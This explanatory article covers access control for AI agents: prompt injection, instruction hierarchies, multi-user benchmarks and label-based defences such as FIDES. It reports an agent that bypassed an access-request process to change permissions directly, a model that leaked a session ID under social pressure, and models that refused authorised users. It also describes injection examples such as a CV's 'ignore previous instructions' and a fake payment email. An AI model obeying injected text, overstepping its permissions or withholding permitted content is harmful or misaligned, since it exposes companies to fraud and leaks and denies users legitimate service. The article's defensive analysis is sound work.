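# Principal identity and permission models in AI agent access control

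## Agents, prompt injection and access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources. Companies have managed it for decades with user accounts, file permissions and approval rules, but AI agents complicate it. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where the model reads inputs and requests tool calls, and ordinary software carries out those calls. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar working description of a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals.

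An AI agent may read a colleague's message, a customer's email and a web page during one task, and then pay a bill. Its developers have to decide whose words may cause which actions, and who may see what the agent has read. Some designs only mark each piece of information as trusted or untrusted. Others record which person or organisation each piece came from and apply that party's permissions.

### The agent loop

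Suppose Alice, who works in finance, asks her company's agent for last quarter's revenue. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, breaks what happens next into five steps. In Alice's case they look like this:

1. The company's application sends the model Alice's question and a list of available tools, one of which queries the accounts database.
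2. The model replies with a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The application runs the query.
4. The application sends the model a new input, made up of the original messages, the model's own request and the query result.
5. The application goes round again until the model replies without requesting a tool.

The model can act only by producing a request, which a program then carries out. (For a few tools, such as web search, that program runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the company's.) Plain code can therefore inspect the requested action just before step 3 and refuse it, whatever text led the model to request it.

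*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles its model's input. Codex puts the instructions, the user's message and the tool results into one list, which becomes a single sequence of tokens, the integers that represent fragments of text. It adds each new tool result to the end and runs the model again on the whole sequence. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. An email that the agent read at the second call is still in the input at the fortieth, unless the software has shortened the history.

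Items in the list carry a role. OpenAI's interface has four, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. But one role can cover content from different sources. In Anthropic's loop, when the application runs a tool, the result goes back in its own block inside a message with the user role, so Alice's question and whatever the tool fetched share a role. The model may also disregard these labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, because commands and documents are both natural language in the same context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once).

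### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that did not come from the requester, meaning the person or other party whose request the agent is carrying out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given the system an instruction without ever logging in to it.

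In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the system later reads. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types text meant to override the developer's instructions. Early work focused mostly on the direct form. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) changed that by demonstrating working indirect attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications built for the study. The indirect form is the worse problem for permissions because the user has signed in properly and made a reasonable request, and the attacker's instructions are in the documents the system reads to carry it out.

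Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no similar protection, because they process instructions and data alike as text from which to predict the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to some text or by marking which parts are data, but he doubts that these measures will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

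A further difficulty is that even a very attentive reader cannot tell from a document's wording who wrote it. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the example of a user, Ava, who writes a document and asks an agent to follow it. This can be safe, but following the same document, word for word, becomes unsafe if an attacker could have written it. Some record outside the model therefore has to establish who wrote the document.

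### Principals, permissions and the access matrix

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define it as a user or another agent that can author information, and they account for a document through its author. Access control for agents needs both definitions. A stranger with no rights in a company is still a principal under the second, because the stranger's email can end up in the model's input.

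A permission is a recorded right of one principal to perform one action or read one resource. In *AC4A*, a framework for controlling what agents can reach, Sharma and Grossman (2026) write a permission as a pair of a resource, such as the calendar events of 15 October 2026, and an action, such as read. They object that current agents get either full access or none. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, the user has to let it read and change everything else there too. Their framework intercepts each call, works out which permissions it needs and allows it only if someone has granted them all. They acknowledge that the framework does not check whether a permitted action is a good idea. If a user asks for room on the calendar and has granted write access, the agent can still delete a meeting to make room.

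Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what they may do. People often confuse the two, perhaps because a single sign-in screen seems to handle both. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (2026). His team had an assistant that was meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. There was no attacker, and the tester's identity was not in doubt. This is one anecdote from a trade publication, but it shows that after a valid sign-in establishes a user's identity, someone still has to decide what the agent may do on that user's behalf.

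The standard way to represent authorisation is the access matrix, which *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) set out in general form. The rows stand for whoever can act (Lampson calls them "domains", and in the simplest case each user is one), and the columns stand for the objects to be protected. The cell A[i, j] lists what i may do to j, such as "read" or "write", and an empty cell means no access. Real systems rarely store the whole matrix, since most of it is empty. They may instead store each column with its object, as an access control list, or each row with the party it describes, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and carries the right to use it. Lampson also gives rules by which one party can pass rights to another.

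All of this depends on knowing which row of the access matrix to look in. In Lampson's example, process 6389 sends a message containing the numbers 31, 45 and 9, and the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number from its own knowledge of the sender, who cannot alter it. In an email that opens "Hi, it's Alice from finance", the greeting is like 31, 45 and 9 because the sender wrote it. If the agent's software pastes the email into the prompt and keeps no separate record of the sender, there is no equivalent of 6389 to identify who sent it.

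### The confused deputy

Checking the matrix doesn't help much if the software checks the wrong row. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, which translates users' code, permission to write usage statistics to a file in a system directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

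A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own or its user's rights for a party who lacks them. Hardy traces the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever was running it. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities. With these, a user who wants output in a file must give the compiler a capability granting access to that file, which a user without rights to the billing records does not have.

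An agent with broad rights and an inbox is in much the same position as the compiler, and probably a worse one, because the compiler took a file name in one known place, while a model takes in free text, and any sentence may affect any tool call or argument. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers could repair the classical deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, chiefly with fixed safeguards outside the model. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

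Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gave the first formal account, within a model programming language, of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks, and related this to integrity. Integrity concerns who may have influenced a piece of data, while confidentiality concerns who may see it. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised modification, unauthorised release and denial of use as separate violations, and note that a saboteur need not see the information he changes. If a stranger emails a false bank account number and an agent uses it to pay a genuine invoice, the money is lost without any breach of confidentiality, because the stranger has read nothing. If an agent answers an engineer's question accurately but includes figures that only finance may read, it breaches confidentiality even though no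 stranger influenced the answer. Some systems therefore label data for integrity, confidentiality or both, and carry the labels over to whatever a program derives from the data.

### Alice, Bob and Mallory

A small company makes these ideas easier to hold on to. Alice works in finance and Bob in engineering. They are equally trusted employees, and they share one agent. Mallory is an outsider, a principal with no permissions in the company. Their access matrix looks like this:

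| Principal | Standing | Read revenue | Pay invoices | Merge code | Post in the team channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | employee, finance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bob | employee, engineering | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mallory | outsider | no | no | no | no |

Mallory can only send email, but that is enough to reach the model if the agent reads the company's incoming mail. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates prompt injection with a similar case, in which an unknown sender's message contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails from the user's inbox and forward them.

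Alice's and Bob's rows differ because their jobs differ, and the difference isn't a judgment of either person. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a gate agent can print a flight's passenger list but a reservations agent can't, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. The AI agent works for both Alice and Bob, so across their requests it has to be able to do everything in the table's four right-hand columns, which is more than either of them may do. The Forum notes that established standards for managing identity, such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, assume a single authenticated principal. A shared agent has at least two, not counting the people whose documents it reads.

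David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. He applies it to email from random outsiders, concluding that a model that reads such email should have no access to privileged tools. The company could enforce this by recording only whether it trusts each person. This example doesn't show whether the agent needs to know more than that Alice and Bob are trusted and Mallory is not.

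## Relying on the model to rank and separate users

The easiest way to let Alice and Bob share an agent is to tell the model who they are and rely on its judgement. The company adds a paragraph to the prompt saying that Alice may see revenue, that Bob may not, and that the model should not take orders from strangers. Since 2024, developers have trained models to do part of this job by ranking the sources of their input. Telling two legitimate users apart is a separate problem that researchers have only recently begun to test.

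### Ranked message roles

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the chat models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full rights over the machine. They proposed that a model should rank text by the type of message it arrives in. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier outputs, then tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a developer's car sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to, but it should not obey a customer who tells it to forget its instructions and sell a car for $1.

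"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to prioritise higher-ranked instructions using two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into pieces at different levels, and the model learned to answer as if it had seen the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Every instruction in a web page or tool result counted as conflicting, and a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote the injections.

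After fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, Wallace and colleagues reported that its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, improved by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the method is still in use. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published recipes. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct role labels have become a security requirement for developers of the surrounding software, because models learn to give more weight to any text with a privileged label.

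OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has an authority level. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and say that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it. The *Model Spec* therefore describes how OpenAI wants a model to behave, but it does not block a tool call when the model behaves differently.

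This kind of ranking can help against Mallory, whose email arrives as a tool result, the lowest level. It helps much less with Alice and Bob, who rank equally because both are users. A developer can state in the system message what each of them handles, but the model then has to apply that instruction correctly every time. Adding another level would not solve the problem, because Alice and Bob are each allowed to do things the other is not.

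### Two users in one role

Wallace and colleagues describe a typical product as having up to three parties, only one of which is a user: the builder, the main user and third parties whose text comes in through tools.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the assumption of a single user to the training data. Instruction-tuning data normally has a system role, a user role and an assistant role. When several people take part, software usually puts all their messages in the user role, with labels such as "userA:" and "userB:". None of the interfaces they tested offered a separate role for each person. Preference training has a similar limitation. It typically reduces what people want to a single score, which doesn't record that an answer might suit one user and harm another.

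Shared conversations are already an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes one for consumers, and Mastra's *Multi-user threads*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, recommends them for reviews in which people have different authority. In Mastra's framework, the developer records the speaker in the message's attributes, and the software wraps the message in a user tag containing those attributes. If the speaker's name comes from a verified sign-in, the tag is a good record of who spoke. But the model receives the tag as text alongside what the users typed, and its effect on the response depends on the model.

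### What Muses-Bench measured

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Muses-Bench to test how well models manage in this position, and ran 26 models on it. Each user is a simulated employee with a job, an authority level from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a chief executive), and habits such as being strict or relaxed about security. The software labels every message with its sender in one of three formats. The benchmark has three scenarios.

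In the instruction-following scenario, two to ten users give the agent instructions, some of which conflict. The prompt states that the user with higher authority takes precedence. One score measures how well the model picks the right instructions to follow. If A is the set it accepts and V is the set it should accept, the score is F1 = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|), which falls both when the model accepts a wrong instruction and when it rejects a right one. A second score, execution accuracy, is the share of checkable constraints (such as a word limit) that the finished answer satisfies.

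The access-control scenario is the closest to Alice and Bob's situation. The prompt names a restricted resource, lists the users who may have it, and tells the model to give them the full content and refuse everyone else. This list doesn't depend on seniority. Some unauthorised users simply ask, while others falsely claim authorisation, press for urgency or play a role. The two scores are

Privacy = 1 − (unauthorised users who received a leak ÷ all unauthorised users)

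Utility = authorised users who received the content ÷ all authorised users

A response counts as a leak if it contains one of that case's secret strings or announces that the agent is granting access. An authorised user counts as served only if the response contains the required content.

In the third scenario, the agent has to arrange a meeting. In half the cases everyone gives their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it.

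The table shows six of the 26 models, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
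| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked secrets, but it failed to give about two in five authorised users something they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all authorised users, but also many unauthorised ones. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both measures, so a model can protect secrets without withholding as much from authorised users as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even so, a privacy score of 98.1 means that roughly one in fifty unauthorised users got the secret, although the prompt named everyone allowed to have it.

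### Longer conversations and conflicting orders

Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a single-question test would have made it look almost perfect. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. In one transcript, it refused an unauthorised user access to a vault, then handed over the session ID after the user told a plausible story, while still stating that vault access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the model applied the policy to the vault's interface but not to the information inside.

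They then reran the access-control episodes on four models with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better when the attacker was alone with it, scoring 89.6 for privacy, compared with 78.3 when several people were present. GPT-5.2's privacy score instead fell from perfect to 68.1 when the attacker was alone, while its utility rose from 60.3 to 99.5 when the authorised user was alone. GPT-5.2 seems to have got its perfect score by being more cautious with everyone when several people were present, rather than by telling them apart.

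Conflicting instructions reduced accuracy too. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the constraints when users' instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2 to 91.2, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4 to 82.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. The conflict may not explain the whole drop, because the conflicting tasks were apparently harder to begin with, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When that model received one user's request at a time, it scored 87.3 on tasks from the compatible set and 66.5 on tasks from the conflicting set.

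Giving the model better information about users' identities and authority did not reliably help in tests by Yang and colleagues. They added a register of authenticated identities, roles and authority levels to the prompt, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not clearly change for the other two models. In another version, most of the people with the highest authority had junior titles, and the prompt said that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, so its answers probably depended partly on prior assumptions about which titles outrank others. Alice's permission to pay invoices doesn't depend on her rank, so a model that relies on such assumptions could easily get her case wrong if someone more senior made the request.

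Another model, DeepSeek V3, played the users in the access-control and meeting scenarios. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o mini in tests of three of the models, the privacy scores did not clearly change, but meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points. The access-control results therefore seem more robust than the meeting results. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases plausible, which is some evidence that the scenarios are realistic, but simulated employees, unlike real ones, don't have informal understandings with one another or months in which to try things.

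The benchmark is also lenient in two ways. Its software always attributes a message to its true sender, so the models never have to work out whether "Alice" is really Alice. The scoring also checks mainly for listed strings, so it could miss a secret that a model paraphrased.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The models in Muses-Bench had a list of authorised people. Much of what Alice shouldn't tell Bob isn't on any list, but she would still be expected to know not to share it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know this too. It is based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends what to whom, about whom and on what terms.

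In each of CI-Work's 125 cases, an employee asks an agent to write to someone, such as a manager, a colleague or an outside partner. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and meeting records, which by default contain four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. In a negotiation, for example, one of the facts to withhold might be the price at which the employee's side would walk away. Because only the employee gives the agent instructions, CI-Work tests what an agent reveals to others but not whose instructions it follows.

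Fu and colleagues count a violation whenever a message reveals any of the sensitive facts. Across nine models, the violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. But DeepSeek-R1 also conveyed only 53% of the facts the recipient needed, compared with 95% for Grok-3. Models that conveyed more of the necessary facts tended to leak more of the sensitive ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

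The more lasting finding may be that small changes to a conscientious employee's request increased violations, even with no attacker involved. GPT-5 committed more violations when the user said the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user also pointed it to relevant sources without first checking them for sensitive material, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the agent passed on fewer of the facts that the recipient needed.

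Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because small models overlook sensitive details in long documents and so cannot leak them. More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-5. A prompt telling it to withhold sensitive information cut violations from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also cut the share of needed facts it conveyed from 93% to 81%. These rates are approximate, since GPT-5.2 wrote the cases and judged the answers, and its judgements agreed with human ones 83% to 91% of the time.

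### Taking the access decision away from the model

Where a list does exist, the company's software can read it and tell the model what to do with each person. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system on this principle and tested it on two of the Muses-Bench scenarios. It has four parts:

1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up what each user may receive before any model runs.
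2. The Mediator, a model call, writes a short plan for each user, such as granting the request or refusing it and offering other help. It receives the authorisation decision as a fixed fact and has orders not to change it.
3. For each user, a separate model call, the Worker, writes the reply. It doesn't see the other users' conversations, so nothing Bob types can reach the call that answers Alice.
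4. The ComplianceChecker, which is again ordinary code, searches each reply for the protected strings and replaces any reply that would give one to an unauthorised user with a stock refusal.

Fan and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one model handles everybody. With the whole system running, all four models scored 100 on privacy. The table also shows what the Workers' replies would have scored without the final check.

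| Model | Privacy, one model for all | Privacy, Workers before the check | Utility, one model for all | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The gain in utility is large because there is much less reason to refuse when a model serves only one user, who is known to be cleared. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues used a different model to play the users and measured a utility of 78.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro without a harness, which would reduce the gain from 39 points to about 21.

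The perfect privacy score warrants more caution because the ComplianceChecker searches for the same strings that the score counts. It stops any reply containing a listed string from reaching an unauthorised user, so a score of 100 follows almost by definition, and neither the check nor the score would detect a secret that was paraphrased or translated. The second column of scores shows that separating the users did little for privacy by itself. Workers serving unauthorised users were presumably still receiving the secret, since a Worker can hardly repeat a secret it has never received. Keeping the secret out of those Workers' prompts would have protected it better than searching the replies afterwards.

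Harness-MU also raised accuracy on conflicting orders, from 87.0 to 97.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 30.9 to 78.1 for GPT-4.1 nano. Some of the gain again came from running the benchmark's own tests on a draft and sending failures back for correction, but this accounted for only about 6.5 points for GPT-4.1 nano. The system uses many more tokens than a single model, but it took 11% less time in the access-control test with DeepSeek V4 Pro because the Workers run in parallel on shorter inputs.

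Harness-MU used code to look up what each user was allowed to do, so no model had to work it out in the middle of an argument with several people. It gave the models no new facts about permissions, since the single model in the comparison also had the list of authorised users.

### Two identical notes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt offer a short proof that training can't solve one kind of case, although GLM-5.3's scores might suggest that better training will eventually make such machinery unnecessary. The proof covers any defence that decides using only the user's request and the information the model has. That information includes the model's input text, its internal states and its own view of whether a passage is an instruction, but not what only the surrounding system has, such as the recorded author of a document and the list of permissions.

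Suppose Alice asks the agent to deal with the note about invoice 1182 in the shared folder. The note says that finance has approved the invoice and that it should be paid today. Alice may have written the note herself the day before, or Mallory may have emailed it and an automatic filter put it in the folder. The note and Alice's request are worded identically in both cases. A deterministic rule that takes only this text as input must therefore allow the payment in both cases or block it in both. To separate them, the rule would also need the note's author as input.

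Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no such rule can stop the payment in Mallory's case and still allow it in Alice's. Their proposition states the result slightly too strongly, as no such rule being able to guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes through. A rule that refuses everything does guarantee this, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

The argument depends little on the rule being deterministic. A randomized rule would allow the payment with the same probability in both runs, so it could always block Mallory's payment only if it always blocked Alice's too.

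They also assume the worst about the model's behaviour. This makes almost no difference when the notes are identical, because even the best model would receive the same tokens in both runs and be equally likely to request the payment in each. The assumption matters when the texts differ. Real injections often look odd, with hidden text or orders unrelated to the task, and a well-trained model can learn to notice. In those cases the worst-case assumption shows only that the model gives no guarantee, and a company with little at stake may decide it does not need one. A company whose agent pays invoices should set a higher standard, particularly since Mallory can copy the wording of a real note.

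The premise most open to challenge is that the text contains no sign of its author, because software can add one. If every document reached the model with a verified line naming its writer, as messages do in a shared thread with user tags, the two inputs would differ and the proof would no longer apply. The model would then rely on an outside record of authorship as well as the wording. The software would also have to stop Mallory from typing a convincing tag into the note. The model would still have to act on the tag, and the models in Muses-Bench did not always do so, even when given true names and an explicit list. Software that can verify who wrote the note can also look up that person's permissions itself. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose that it do so, and that it allow an action only if everyone who influenced the action is permitted to perform it.

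### Choosing among permitted actions

A similar argument applies to rules based only on people and their permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two tasks with the same people, the same permissions and the same two available actions, both permitted. Each action completes a different task. Such a rule has identical information in both tasks, so it must either choose an action without regard to the task or refuse both.

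An access matrix can show that Alice may read revenue figures and pay invoices, but it doesn't show which she wants to do now, so something has to interpret her request. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore favour a mixed design, in which a check outside the model determines which actions are allowed and the model picks the useful one from among them. They don't claim that every mixed defence divides the work this cleanly, and the design completes the task only if the model does its part well. In Harness-MU, code had already determined which users could have the secret, but GPT-4.1 nano still failed to give it to about two in five of them.

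## Trusted and untrusted labels enforced outside the model

When an agent's software fetches Mallory's email, it can label the text as coming from the inbox, regardless of how the model later interprets it. In the simplest scheme, the two-label model, every piece of data is labeled either trusted or untrusted, and ordinary code checks the label before the agent does anything important.

### Two values and a combining rule

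Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe this scheme as a building block of FIDES, a larger system they developed at Microsoft. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔, pronounced "join", stands for the combination of labels. One untrusted sentence among a thousand trusted pages makes the whole collection untrusted, and adding more trusted pages doesn't change that.

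Costa and colleagues give each of the model's outputs the join of the labels on everything in its input. A more precise label is hard to assign because there is no exact way to trace which parts of its input a language model used. A tool's result takes the label of the call, joined with the labels of whatever data the tool read.

The policy applies to consequential tool calls, such as paying a bill. If ℓ₀ is the label on the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the arguments, the software makes the call only when

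ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The company has to decide which tools count as consequential and choose a starting label for everything the agent can read. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the developer's instructions as trusted by default.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. The idea also resembles David C's rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges, but has only two levels.

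### What happens to Mallory's email

Suppose Alice asks the agent to list this morning's emails from suppliers. Mallory has sent one that looks like a supplier's, with a line telling the agent to pay £4,000 into her account. The company marks all incoming mail as untrusted.

| Event | Label on the new item | Label on the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | T | T |
| The model requests the inbox tool | T | T |
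| The tool returns the emails, including Mallory's | U | U |
| The model requests a payment to Mallory | U | U |
| The software checks the label and refuses the payment | | U |

The payment doesn't go through, even though the model has followed the injected instructions. The code that blocks it never reads Mallory's email, so it doesn't matter whether her instructions are crude or copied word for word from a real supplier's. The label depends only on where the text came from, so this design avoids the problem of the two identical notes.

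### After one untrusted email

Alice now reads the agent's list and tells it to pay a genuine invoice from a supplier she knows. Her message is trusted, but the conversation still contains the morning's mail, and T ⊔ U = U, so the software refuses this payment too. It would have refused even if Mallory had never written and the inbox had held only newsletters.

Alice can start a new conversation and type in the invoice details herself, or the company can let her approve the payment by hand. Manual approval is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating data as more trusted than its label indicates. But if the agent asks for approval every few minutes, people stop reading what they approve. Costa and colleagues mention this fatigue and that attackers could exploit it through social engineering.

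They also measured how much work the policy prevents. In this literature, a planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step, including the model it consults. Their basic planner is an ordinary agent loop with labels added. Running GPT-4o on simulated tasks in the workplace chat service Slack, it completed 93.3% of them without the policy and 20.0% with it. Neither test included attacks.

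### Planning without seeing untrusted text

An agent can sometimes do something useful with a document without reading it. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, an earlier system built on this observation. The system splits the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner, a language model, writes the steps but receives only trusted information. The executor carries out the steps by following fixed rules and may handle both trusted and untrusted information. A security monitor between them keeps untrusted results from getting back to the planner.

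If a user asks f-secure to summarise an untrusted file, the planner writes a step to open the file. The monitor stores the contents and gives the planner only a reference to them. The planner then writes a step to summarise the referenced contents. The executor starts a separate copy of the model to do this, and the summary goes to the user without passing through the planner.

Wu and colleagues prove that in their formal model an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps, and they report that the system stopped every attack they tried. An attacker can still corrupt the data the steps work on, so the summary may be wrong. Costa and colleagues later objected that the implementation, unlike the formal model, lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly.

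The separation also rules out some ordinary requests. A planner that never receives untrusted results can't base its next step on them, so it can't, for example, read an email and then decide whether to reply.

### How FIDES recovers some of the lost work

FIDES starts from the same separation but hides less from the model. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label on each part with the label on the conversation. It leaves in view any part that wouldn't change the conversation's label, stores the rest in memory as variables, and gives the model only the variables' names. For example, the model might see an email's timestamp but only a name such as #read_emails_0.body in place of its body, which keeps the conversation trusted.

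The model can then pass a variable to a tool by name. If Alice asks the agent to send Bob her three latest emails over Slack, the model requests a call to the messaging tool with the variable as the text, and the software substitutes the real emails just before sending. Mallory's words reach Bob, but they did not influence the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. FIDES can apply a different rule to each argument, so the company can require the recipient to come from a trusted context while allowing untrusted text in the message.

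A model has to read the emails to summarise them, so FIDES sends the variable to an isolated model that has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable. The idea comes from the "Dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. An email could still contain instructions that lead the isolated model to return an empty summary. If the company can't accept that risk, it can require the arguments to be trusted as well as the call, but then the agent can't send the summary.

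Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the variable's contents. The planner can open the variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted. FIDES offers an alternative that exposes the planner to less untrusted content. The isolated model answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces the restriction by preventing the model from producing text outside a specified format. The label then records the answer's type as well as its trustworthiness, so an untrusted yes or no gets (U, bool) and untrusted free text gets (U, string).

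Restricting the format of untrusted data matters because an attacker needs room to write an instruction. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information and a choice from eight options at most three, while free text has no fixed limit. A company may reasonably decide to let a tool run after the planner has seen an untrusted yes or no, but not after it has seen an untrusted paragraph. That decision endorses a whole class of answers in advance.

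### A meeting request in five steps

One worked task in Costa and colleagues combines all of this. The user asks the agent to read the three latest emails, check them for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar.

1. The planner calls the email tool. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the planner its name.
2. The planner has the isolated model check the variable for a meeting request and restricts the answer to yes or no.
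3. The planner opens the answer, which is yes.
4. The planner has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants. The software stores these in a second variable, which the planner doesn't open.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second variable as its argument.

Under the plain two-label policy, the software would refuse step 5, because the answer in step 3 came from untrusted emails and so made the conversation untrusted. The task succeeds only if the company accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers for this tool. Mallory can then turn a no into a yes, but she can't make the planner do anything other than create an event.

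Mallory does control what the event contains, because step 5 uses the details from her email. A false meeting is a nuisance, but Alice can delete it. The same five steps would be a bad way to pay invoices, because Mallory could send a false invoice, get a yes in step 3 and supply her own account number in step 4. To prevent that, the company would have to require a trusted payee, and the agent would have to get the account number from a source Mallory can't edit, such as the company's list of suppliers.

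### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks set in an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. They paired every task with every attack in its setting, using injected text written as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

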